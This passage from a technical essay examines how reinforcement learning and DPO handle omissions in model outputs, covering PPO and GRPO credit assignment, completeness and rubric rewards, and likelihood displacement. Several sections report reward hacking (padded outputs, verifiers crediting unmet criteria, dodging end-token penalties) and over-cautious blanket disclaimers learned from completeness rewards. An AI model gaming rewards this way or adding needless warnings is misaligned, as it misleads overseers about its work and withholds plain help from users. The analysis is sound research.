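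Ramos and colleagues mention omission only as an example of an error type. Their rewards can reflect a missing phrase in two ways. xCOMET might mark a neighbouring word, though the paper describes no convention for this. The translation also gets no points for words it doesn't contain, so leaving out two correct words means 16 fewer points. But adding two unnecessary words that xCOMET accepts would gain 16 points, so this second effect rewards length as much as completeness.

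Neither project reports separate results for omissions. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the ChrF score for English to French fell from 67.6 to 60.1, and it fell about as far with the other four reward scales. Missing content could cause such a drop, because ChrF measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human one, and its usual form gives more weight to covering the human translation than to avoiding extra text. However, BLEU, which compares word sequences, rose slightly, and ChrF was stable for English to German, so the evidence is inconclusive.

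More recent tools still tie errors to words that are present. The basic prompt in *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) tells a language model to copy each error exactly from the translation, so there is nowhere to record missing text. *P2TPO* (2026), which covers document transcription, also notes that an omitted element has no span in the output. Developers who want to train on omissions therefore first have to convert them into errors on words that are present, for instance with the right-hand rule, and the translation experiments don't show how well that would work.

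### When the penalty is useful

A penalty on the following token can work by itself if the model sometimes writes the missing content. Suppose the model samples many labels, and any token other than "with" at that position receives a penalty of 1. On average, the penalties on "daily", "each" and other tokens partly cancel, leaving the same update as a reward of 1 whenever the model writes "with". If p is the probability of "with", this update raises its logit by p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.10.

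Training directly towards "with" would raise its logit by 0.90 per example, ten times as much as the penalties would. If "with" had a probability of only 0.001, the penalties would raise its logit by about 0.001 on average, and a typical group of samples wouldn't include the word at all.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that training with penalties alone improved results on reasoning problems, whether the model had one attempt or many. The paper attributes this to the penalties suppressing wrong steps and moving probability to plausible alternatives the model already favoured. That shift can repair an omission if the missing phrase is one of those alternatives.

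If every sampled label lacks the phrase, GRPO gives them all the same reward and so produces no update. *Know What You Know* (2026) handles such groups by giving every output a constant advantage of −1. This produces an update, but it only moves probability to other tokens. In example A, "each" would again gain the most at first.

In that case, the training needs a positive example. The last row of the first table combines one step against "daily" with one in favour of "with". The opposing changes to the logit of "each" cancel exactly, and the probability of "with" reaches 0.343, compared with 0.301 without the penalty. Most of the gain comes from the positive example. The penalty mainly makes "daily" less likely, and some of the probability that "daily" loses still goes to "each".

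## Penalizing the end of the output or the whole output

The answer in example C became faulty only when the model ended it without the warning "Do not drink alcohol". Many training methods handle such omissions with one score for the finished output, but that score reaches the tokens in different ways:

- An end-token penalty falls on the end token alone.
- PPO adds the score to the last token's reward, and a learned value function spreads its effect backwards.
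- GRPO gives every token in the output the same advantage.

The first two are easy to confuse because the score arrives at the end in both.

### The same omission under each method

Suppose, as before, that the model's chance of including the warning is 0.30 at the start, still 0.30 after it states the dose, 0.10 after it states the times, and 0.05 after it states the length of the course. It then ends the answer without the warning and scores 0.

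PPO first computes how much each step changed the expected reward:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

Here r is the reward for the step, V is the predicted reward still to come, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The advantage adds the later changes with shrinking weights:

A(t) = δ(t) + γλδ(t + 1) + (γλ)²δ(t + 2) + …

The table uses γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, treats each sentence as one step, and assumes that the value function predicts the chances exactly. For GRPO, it assumes that 30% of the sample group contain the warning and subtracts that average from the score of 0. (GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation, which would turn −0.30 into −0.65.)

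| Part of the answer | End-token penalty | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 0 | −0.28 | −0.30 |
| Times | 0 | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| Length of course | 0 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| End token | −1 | −0.05 | −0.30 |

PPO penalizes the end token least, even though the score arrives there. By that point the value function already predicts that the answer will fail, so the score differs little from the prediction. Most of the penalty falls on the sentence about times, where a warning became less likely, and on the sentence before it.

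If the value function has learned nothing and predicts 0.30 throughout, the only change comes at the end. The end token gets −0.30, and the penalty shrinks by 5% with each step back, so a token 20 places earlier gets about −0.11. So where PPO's penalty falls depends on how well the value function predicts omissions.

### Penalizing only the end token

In example C, a penalty on the end token falls in the right place but may have little effect. Suppose that after stating the length of the course, the model gives the end token a probability of 0.90, "I" (the start of "I hope this helps") 0.06, and "Do" (the start of the warning) 0.04. The table shows the results of the softmax update from the previous section, again with a step size of 1.

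| Update | End token | "I" | "Do" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| One step against the end token | 0.885 | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| Ten steps against the end token | 0.062 | 0.774 | 0.165 |
| One step in favour of "Do" | 0.694 | 0.107 | 0.198 |

One penalty lowers the end token's probability by only 0.015, because the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. If the model had been less sure about stopping, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the same step would have lowered the end token's probability from 0.50 to 0.32. The penalty is therefore weakest when the model habitually stops too early.

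About 64% of the lost probability goes to "I", the most likely continuation. After ten penalty steps, the model would usually keep writing, but it would add a polite closing remark instead of the warning. A single step in favour of "Do" makes the warning more likely than ten penalty steps do.

If the model writes "I hope this helps" and then stops, it receives the penalty again, because the warning is still missing. The model can avoid the penalty by writing until it reaches the length limit, because the output then has no end token. A developer can prevent this by scoring the last token of every output, whether or not it is an end token.

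The end token also appears in complete answers, so penalizing it could make the model less likely to end those answers too. By the approximation in the previous section, the effect of penalizing one stop on another is proportional to 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 when both have a probability of 0.90, and to 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 when both have a probability of 0.50. Complete answers that the model is unsure about ending are therefore the most likely to get longer.

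### How Fine-Grained RLHF records missing information

Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Wu and colleagues, uses an influential version of the single score for omissions. It has local rewards for errors that have a position in the output, and one completeness reward for how much of the required content the output contains.

The researchers gave the model ambiguous questions and Wikipedia passages containing the answers. They first trained T5-large, an older language model, on 1,000 human-written answers. Annotators then examined one output for each of 2,853 further training questions and marked each place where the text was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, or where a statement was false or unverifiable.

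For missing information, annotators marked the passage sentences that contained it. Like the source tags in translation, these marks record the content but not where it belongs in the output. The instructions required the output to include an answer to the question if the passages contained it, but a supporting detail only if a human-written answer also included it. Finally, the annotators corrected each output with small local edits.

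Annotators judged 75% of the outputs incomplete. Of the passage sentences with missing information, 31% contained an answer to the question, 42% a major supporting detail and 27% a minor one. Two people annotated a subset of the outputs and agreed on whether the output was complete in 85% of cases. If each had labelled 75% of outputs incomplete at random, they would have agreed 62.5% of the time, so the judgements were fairly reliable but not always clear-cut.

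### The completeness reward model

To train the completeness reward model, the researchers sampled four outputs for each question and used the corrected output as a reference. A program matched each part of the reference and the samples to the most similar sentence in the passage. Of two samples, the one that missed less of the reference's information counted as better. This produced 6,821 pairs. The researchers checked 50 of the matches by hand and found over 90% correct.

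The reward model learns from these pairs by minimizing

L = −log σ(R(better) − R(worse))

where R is the model's score for an output and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). If both outputs get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the better one leads by two points, it is 0.13. As with the averaged token scores described earlier, only the difference matters. Here that doesn't favour longer or shorter outputs by itself, because each output gets the completeness score once, whatever its length.

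The model picked the more complete output in 70.9% of pairs. A reward model the researchers trained on overall human preferences picked the preferred output in only 57.2% of its own pairs. They take this as a sign that a specific question is easier to judge than overall quality. But the program derived the completeness pairs from text overlap, which a model may learn more easily than human preferences.

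During reinforcement learning, the rewards had the following weights:

| Error type | Unit that receives a score | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Each part of a sentence between commas or semicolons | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable statements | Each sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole output | Output of the completeness model | 0.3 |

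Fine-Grained RLHF places each reward on the last token of its unit. PPO then uses a value function to spread the completeness score to earlier tokens, so the end token isn't the only one penalized.

These weights also reward length regardless of completeness. A true, relevant sentence without commas earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. A true but irrelevant one earns −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so adding it still increases the total.

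### What the completeness reward changed

Human annotators compared the completeness of outputs for 200 test questions. Fine-Grained RLHF won 39 comparisons against ordinary preference-based RLHF, lost 19 and tied the rest. It also won 44 and lost 34 against a model trained on human-written answers to all the training questions, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then removed one reward at a time. In the table, the relevance and factuality columns give the share of units that the reward models judged free of errors. The completeness column gives the completeness model's average score. (The paper gives no unit for length, but the limit was 200 tokens.)

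| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| All but completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |
| All but factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| All but relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |

With the completeness reward, outputs were about 8% longer and slightly less relevant than without it. The factuality reward had a larger effect on length, probably because the model earned it for every true sentence.

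Without the relevance reward, the model copied large parts of the passages. When asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012, the model recounted the accident and the salvage, gave the total cost of about $2 billion, and then repeated the figure in the next sentence. Nothing discouraged repetition, and copying scored well on both completeness and factuality, so the completeness reward alone can't account for the jump to 179.

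Changing the relevance weight had a similar effect. On the test set, lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average length from 75 to 110 and the completeness score from −0.231 to 0.241, while the relevance score fell from 0.637 to 0.425. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between including everything relevant and including only what is relevant. They held the completeness weight at 0.3, so this comparison doesn't show what a stronger completeness reward would do.

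### Completeness rewards from rubrics

More recent projects often measure completeness with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model, the verifier, checks which criteria an output meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, and GRPO applies it to every token. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, meeting one more adds 0.1 to the reward, however much text that takes.

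The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to things an output should contain and only 8.6% to errors or content it should avoid. During training on the medical questions, the share of required content the model included rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

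Three leading language models also rated the medical answers without seeing the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. They had instructions to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors, which may have contributed to this reversal. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and ran each training configuration only once.

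The longer answers contained more false claims, which seems to be mainly because they made more claims overall. When the researchers followed the same prompts through training, the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with how many of the content criteria the answers met.

The verifier can also miss an omission, so a model can earn rewards for completeness without supplying what is missing. When GPT-4o-mini was the verifier for the medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all runs, 36.0% of the wrong credits went to outputs that met only part of a criterion, and 34.6% went to outputs that never stated the required content or left out the required support for it.

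### Why outputs grow

Scoring the whole output can reward text that doesn't affect the score. Suppose half the answers in example C end with "I hope this helps". The alcohol warning appears in 45% of those answers and 15% of the others, perhaps because longer answers tend to include more. The average score is 0.30, so under GRPO the closing remark gets an average advantage of 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. Training therefore makes the remark more common, even though it doesn't supply the warning.

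*Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) calls a similar problem "reward leakage". The task was to complete one line of code, but models often wrote many lines. If the first line was correct, the later ones also received credit, so the models learned to write too much. The researchers added a length reward so that only the first line would receive credit.

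Similarly, when an answer lacks the warning, GRPO penalizes the correct dose as much as the decision to stop. As the previous section explained, this can keep correct answers from becoming more likely.

Averaging over tokens favors long outputs in another way. Wu and colleagues divide each output's update by its number of tokens. If a method with this averaging gives every token an advantage of −0.30, each token contributes −0.006 in a 50-token answer but only −0.003 in a 100-token answer. Padding an incomplete answer to twice its length therefore halves the penalty on each token.

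Researchers often add a length reward or penalty to counter this growth. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write how-to instructions with a pass-or-fail reward. The main runs added a second reward for staying close to the length of a reference, and the runs without it were preliminary. The table compares these results with the other measured effects.

| Source | Comparison | Average length |
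|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Without and with the completeness reward | 94 and 102 |
| Wu and colleagues | With and without the relevance reward | 102 and 179 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medical questions | Before and after rubric training | 2,086 and 5,778 characters |
| *How2Everything*, 4B model | With and without the length reward | 98 and 130 tokens |
| *How2Everything*, 8B model | With and without the length reward | 97 and 149 tokens |

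The two models in *How2Everything* scored higher without the length reward, at 54.4 against 43.5 and 67.0 against 48.6. The paper attributes this to "verbosity hacking", although some of the extra text may have been useful. The score alone can't separate the two. (Training on preference pairs can also lengthen outputs, for reasons that belong with that method.)

Other projects penalize length directly. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) added a length penalty after reward hacking produced excessively long answers to open-ended questions. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one for long factual answers. That penalty is zero up to a certain length, then falls linearly to −1 at the maximum length.

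A length penalty can make the model omit the warning again. If each word reduces the reward by c, including the four-word alcohol warning increases the total reward only if the completeness reward rises by more than 4c. A penalty that starts at a threshold avoids this for short answers, but above the threshold it penalizes a necessary warning as much as padding of the same length.

### Missing caveats

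Completeness rewards are a natural way to train models to include caveats, since a text can be accurate and fluent without them. One common type of caveat limits the scope of a claim. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases, and most models overgeneralized even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

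In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in human ones. An editor could fix many such errors by adding text, such as "in adults over 60" to a claim about patients. But a summary can also broaden a claim without omitting anything, by changing "helped" to "helps", so this figure isn't a count of omissions.

For medical answers, the evidence depends heavily on what counts as a caveat. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. Questions about medication safety and drug interactions, the category closest to example C, had the lowest rate, 2.5% across all years.

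The researchers counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They didn't count advice to consult a doctor. The figure for 2022 also comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A broader definition gives a very different result. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave 227 real patient queries to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. In 97% of the 908 answers, the model advised seeing a medical professional, at least if symptoms got worse.

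*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) measured both kinds of statement in 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. The models recommended a professional in 85% of answers but said they were unqualified in only 11%. Both earlier findings can therefore be true, because current models often don't state their own limits but usually refer the user to someone else.

The rates also vary with the model and the task. Twenty-one of the 41 models included the statement about being unqualified in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91%. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about back pain, found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers about images, a figure based on just 50 answers.

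None of these medical studies measures the kind of caveat in example C. An answer that ends with "consult your doctor" would count as cautious in two of them, even if it never mentioned alcohol.

### From missing caveats to blanket warnings

Rewarding completeness can teach a model to add caveats everywhere, much as insertion-only corrections can teach it to add "with food" to every label. If the training set covers only medicines that are dangerous with alcohol, a model that always warns scores as well as one that warns only when necessary. If the developer adds an equal number of questions about medicines that are safe with alcohol and gives a point for leaving the warning out, the selective model scores 100% and the one that always warns scores 50%.

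The right amount of caution also depends on the stakes. Let b be the benefit of a necessary warning, c the cost of an unnecessary one, and p the probability that the warning is necessary. Including it is worthwhile if

p > c / (b + c)

If b and c are equal, the model should warn when p is above 0.5. If a missing warning is nine times as bad as an unnecessary one, the threshold falls to 0.1, and many justified warnings will turn out to have been unnecessary. But if training doesn't penalize unnecessary warnings, c and the threshold are both zero, so the model has an incentive to warn whenever there is any chance that a warning is needed.

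This incentive may lead to more disclaimers without much improvement in safety, as in the rubric experiment. Criteria that called for a safety disclaimer made up 8.4% of the rubric weight. The trained model met 60.4% of them, compared with 25.6% before training, yet the judges' safety rating fell slightly. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the share of disclaimer criteria met rose from 45.4% to 56.2%, and the safety rating barely changed. These criteria apply only where the rubric asks for a disclaimer, so the experiment doesn't measure how many unnecessary ones the model added.

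A model can also write a general warning instead of the specific one. About 21% of the verifiers' wrong credits in that experiment went to outputs that were on the right topic but lacked the required claim. In example C, such a verifier might accept "Ask your doctor about interactions" in place of "Do not drink alcohol". The easiest way to earn the reward would then be to write a sentence that fits every medicine.

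The data from Reis and colleagues give a measure of over-warning but don't show its cause. A doctor and a psychologist rated 34% of the queries as low urgency, meaning that online advice was enough at first. Those queries produced 308 answers. Only 135 of all 908 answers lacked an outright recommendation to see a doctor, and four of those were for high-urgency cases. So at least 177 of the 308 low-urgency answers, or 57%, must have contained one, and fifteen called for urgent care.

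The models did make stronger referrals for more serious cases. Some extra caution was also reasonable, since they had only a short written description and couldn't examine the patient. *Curbside Chatbots* offers clearer evidence of excessive caution. Its models recommended consulting a professional in 66% of answers even when the person asking was a clinician, though some of those may have been sensible referrals to a specialist.

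Unnecessary warnings can do harm. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) notes that people who see similar warnings regardless of risk can start to ignore them. *Position* (2025), a paper on overly cautious health advice, argues that such advice can distress people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder and sometimes lead to physical harm. Readers also can't use disclaimers to judge risk if the two are unrelated. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a disclaimer was almost uncorrelated with the share that were potentially harmful, though the comparison covered only ten cases.

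Training on caveats therefore needs complete answers that require no further caveat. The most useful ones closely resemble the faulty answers, such as an answer to the same question about a medicine that is safe with alcohol. If the complete answers are all about cooking or travel, the model can score well by adding the warning whenever a prompt mentions medicine. *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (2026) describes other faults that such a training set could include, such as limitations the source doesn't support and repeated qualifications.

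The scoring also has to count an unnecessary caveat as an error. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark of information-seeking questions, gives full marks for "No disclaimer where none is warranted", as when someone asks what a mortgage is. But it describes a failing answer only as high-stakes advice without a disclaimer or referral. A grader could follow that description and still pass an answer with a needless warning, so training on the score might do little to discourage such warnings.

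## Preference pairs that differ only by an insertion

A correction supplies two outputs for the same prompt, and the editor has already shown which is better, so a developer can use them as a preference pair without scoring any token. The usual method for training on such pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Ren and Sutherland studied. When a correction only inserts text, DPO rewards the inserted words but penalizes the text that follows the gap in the original output.

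### The loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a common assumption about preferences. If two outputs have rewards r₁ and r₂, people prefer the first with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the same function as in the completeness reward model. The researchers then show that a model's own probabilities can play the part of the reward:

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

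Here π(y) is the probability of output y under the model in training, and π₀(y) is its probability under a frozen copy from before the training. The constant β controls how far the model may move from that copy. (The formula leaves out a term that depends only on the prompt, because it cancels in any comparison.) For a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

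Each update raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻. The update weights both changes by β × σ(r(y⁻) − r(y⁺)), which shrinks as r(y⁺) increases relative to r(y⁻). DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor new outputs during training, so it can train on stored corrections.

### What remains when the opening cancels

Write the original as a, b and the correction as a, m, b, where m is the inserted text and b includes the end token. The log-probability of a text is the sum over its tokens, so

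log π(a, m, b) = log π(a) + log π(m | a) + log π(b | a, m)

log π(a, b) = log π(a) + log π(b | a)

The loss depends on the difference between these two lines, in which the shared opening a cancels:

log π(m | a) + log π(b | a, m) − log π(b | a)

DPO therefore raises the probability of the inserted text at the gap. It also raises the probability of the rest of the output when that text follows the insertion, and lowers it when that text directly follows the opening. In example A, the updates are as follows.

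| Text so far | Next token | Direct effect on its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The opening, up to "Take two" | "Take", "two", "tablets" | None |
| Take two tablets | "with" | Up |
| Take two tablets with | "food" | Up |
| Take two tablets with food | "daily" | Up |
| Take two tablets with food daily | End token | Up |
| Take two tablets | "daily" | Down |
| Take two tablets daily | End token | Down |

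The pharmacist marked neither "daily" nor the stop as wrong, but DPO penalizes both because they belong to the rejected label and their terms don't cancel. At the gap, DPO takes one step toward "with" and one away from "daily", the combination that worked best in the earlier table of softmax updates. DPO also rewards "daily" after "with food", which helps keep the word likely where it belongs.

Edit distance happens to penalize the same two tokens as DPO in example A, but it stops after as many tokens as the editor inserted, while DPO continues to the end. If the label had been "Take two tablets daily for ten days", DPO would also lower the probability of "ten" and "days".

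Much of this penalty can cancel in a long output. Training pushes the probability of each token of b up when the inserted text precedes it and down when that text is missing. If the model represents the two contexts alike and gives the token the same probability in both, the two pushes cancel. The remaining penalty falls mostly where the inserted text changes the model's predictions, often close to the gap.

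The penalty also weakens slowly during training. Suppose that after "Take two tablets", the model writes "daily" and stops with probability 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, and writes "with food daily" and stops with probability 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.07. The incomplete label is about eight times as likely. With β = 0.1, the σ part of the weight has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.45 by the time training has made the two labels equally likely. Since the editor never prefers the incomplete label, no finite margin brings the loss to zero, and the penalty continues until the developer stops training.

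### Where the editor puts the insertion

In example C, an editor could insert the alcohol warning right after the dose. The sentences about the times and the length of the course then form b, and DPO makes them less likely directly after the dose. But an equally good answer keeps those sentences there and ends with the warning, so the pair lowers the probability of most of a correct answer. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that DPO does not explicitly push the model towards good responses that are absent from the pairs. Here DPO can even make such responses less likely.

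If the editor puts the warning at the end instead, the whole original answer is the shared opening and b is only the end token. DPO then penalizes only the stop, which matches the best attainable score. So when missing content could go in several places, a developer should build the pair with it in the latest acceptable one. In example B, the identity check should go directly before the refund, so that the order lookup stays in the shared opening.

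### When the preferred text loses probability

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. Suppose the corrected label's log-probability falls from −4 to −5 while the original's falls from −2 to −6. The difference, corrected minus original, rises from −2 to 1, so the loss falls even though the corrected label has lost 63% of its probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They first looked for it by training a model on one prompt and two one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

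The same thing happened in safety training. The researchers had two models each write two answers to every prompt in a set of unsafe prompts, then used DPO to favour refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training often lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%.

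This can happen because both texts depend on the same parameters. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A small DPO step changes the log-probability of the preferred text in proportion to

g⁺ · g⁺ − g⁺ · g⁻

The preferred text therefore loses probability when the second product exceeds the first. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this link "gradient entanglement" and finds it in other losses based on the difference between two outputs. Switching to another such loss may not help, because *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) shows that a broad class of them has the same entangled form.

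One remedy is to add a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred text. In the safety experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals. Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement by keeping only the 5% of pairs whose two answers were least alike by the researchers' own measure. A developer with a small collection of corrections may have too few left after discarding 95% of them.

Changing the loss is not guaranteed to help either. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a toy model with three possible answers, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The model has a single parameter, which can raise the middle answer's probability only by lowering the best answer's. When 50 of 60 comparisons were between the middle and worst answers, DPO gave the best answer a probability of 0.21, below the worst answer's 0.32. DPOP, a variant designed to keep the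 preferred text's probability from falling, produced the same wrong order. With ten comparisons of each kind, DPO gave the best answer a probability of 0.48. Real models are far less constrained, but a set of corrections can have a similar imbalance if most editors add one missing fact and few produce a complete answer.

### Are insertions especially at risk?

Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024, as Razin and colleagues report, that preference pairs with a small edit distance cause displacement. If so, insertion-only pairs would be at risk, because their two answers are nearly identical. Razin and colleagues tested the suggestion by ranking the pairs in a public dataset by edit distance and training models on groups of 512. Edit distance didn't predict displacement, and the preferred answers became more probable in almost every group. However, such datasets consist mostly of separately written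 answers, and even their most similar pairs usually differ by much more than two inserted words, so the result doesn't settle whether training on corrections causes displacement.

If each context had its own adjustable logits, a small DPO step would change the log-probability of "with" at the gap in proportion to 1 − p("with") + p("daily"), which is 1 − 0.10 + 0.60 = 1.5 in example A. This number is always positive, so "with" would become more likely, as would the other tokens that DPO raises. The corrected label can therefore lose probability only through parameters that several contexts share.

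The measure that did predict displacement takes those shared parameters into account. A model converts each text so far into a list of numbers, its hidden embedding, from which it predicts the next token. Razin and colleagues add up the embeddings for all positions in the preferred text (S⁺) and in the rejected text (S⁻) and compute

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

CHES stands for "centered hidden embedding similarity". In the paper's tests, groups of preference pairs with higher CHES scores showed more displacement, and the preferred answers gained probability in groups with low scores.

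The sums ignore word order, so it makes no difference that an insertion shifts the later words instead of altering them. The length of the two texts matters a great deal. As a rough approximation, suppose the product of any two embeddings is 1. If the preferred text has n⁺ tokens and the rejected one n⁻, the score is n⁺ × (n⁻ − n⁺). For the three corrections of the medicine label in the first section, counting the end token, this gives:

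- Substitution ("three" becomes "two"): 5 × (5 − 5) = 0
- Deletion (of "large"): 5 × (6 − 5) = 5
- Insertion (of "with food"): 7 × (5 − 7) = −14

Insertions are the safest of the three by this measure. This fits the researchers' observation that the preferred answer tends to be longer in pairs with low scores, which they attribute to nearly all products of embeddings being positive in current models. But the approximation treats every context as equivalent. If the embeddings were averaged instead of added, all three scores would be zero, so insertions appear safer only because they make the preferred answer longer.

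The first of two remaining risks is that DPO does nothing to keep the shared opening probable. Because log π(a) cancels, the loss stays the same if other updates make "Take two tablets" less probable. If the insertion comes near the end of a long answer, the shared opening is almost the whole text. Training the model to imitate the corrected text would help, because the imitation term also covers the opening.

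The other risk is that words similar to the inserted one also become more likely. Razin and colleagues show that probability increases most for tokens whose output vectors (used to compute logits) point in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. In example A, "without" might be similar enough to "with" that the same update makes it more likely too. The model could then write "Take two tablets without food", which is worse than the original label. None of these experiments tested insertion-only pairs, so how often this happens is unknown.

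### Giving the edited words more weight

Plain DPO gives an inserted warning no more weight than any other token that doesn't cancel. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, introduced a dense version for models that describe images. Annotators corrected false passages in about 1,400 answers, and the researchers gave the tokens in corrected passages five times the weight of the others. They replaced the log-probability of an output by

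(1/N) × [Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ × Σ log p(corrected tokens)]

where γ = 5 and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. The division by N prevents longer answers from getting higher scores.

When the annotator replaces a word, both texts have a corrected passage, but after an insertion only the preferred text has one. In example A, N is 5 + 5 × 2 = 15 for the corrected label and 5 for the original. The table compares the resulting weights with those from plain DPO and from a version that averages over tokens.

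| Token (weight for each) | Plain DPO | Average over tokens | RLHF-V weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take", "two", "tablets" | 0 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| "with", "food" | +1 | +0.14 | +0.33 |
| "daily" and end token after "with food" | +1 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| "daily" and end token in the original | −1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The formula has an unintended effect on insertions. The opening, "Take two tablets", is in both labels but no longer cancels, because its tokens count for 1/15 in one label and 1/5 in the other. DPO therefore penalizes it. Increasing γ makes this worse by moving the weight on each opening token toward −0.20, the same as the weight on the misplaced "daily". The reward for "daily" in the right place also shrinks to a third of the penalty for it in the wrong place.

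In longer texts the effect on each token is small. If four inserted tokens join 100 unchanged ones, each opening token gets −0.002, though there may be dozens of them, and each inserted token gets +0.042. Dividing both texts' totals by the same number avoids the problem, because the opening then cancels again. The weights in example A are then in the ratio 0, +5, +1 and −1. This emphasizes the missing content but leaves the penalty on the original unchanged, since the original has no edited passage to emphasize.

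The measured benefit of the weighting was modest. Human reviewers checked 146 answers for false statements. The share with at least one was 74.7% before training, 65.1% after training on ordinary questions about images alone, 57.5% with plain DPO on the corrections and 55.5% with the extra weight. The last two differ by three answers. Errors about numbers were less common with plain DPO (11.6%) than with the extra weight (14.4%). The error types that Yu and colleagues list, such as wrong objects, positions and numbers, also concern false content, so the experiment doesn't test the method on omissions.

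Another approach drops unedited text from the comparison. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) divides each answer into preferred, dispreferred and neutral passages and applies a DPO-style loss only to the first two. In example A, "with food" would be preferred and everything else neutral. This removes the penalty on "daily" and still rewards the inserted words, much as in FIGA. *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) rewards individual tokens, on the grounds that one reward per response is too coarse, but even token-level rewards can't be assigned to a token that is missing from the original.

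### Pairs made by deleting words

Developers can make insertion-only pairs themselves by deleting part of a complete text. Yang, Cheng and colleagues did this in *Reducing Word Omission Errors in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), four years before DPO. They automatically removed words from correct translations of Chinese, German and Russian into English. They made several kinds of incomplete translation by varying the number, frequency and part of speech of the missing words.

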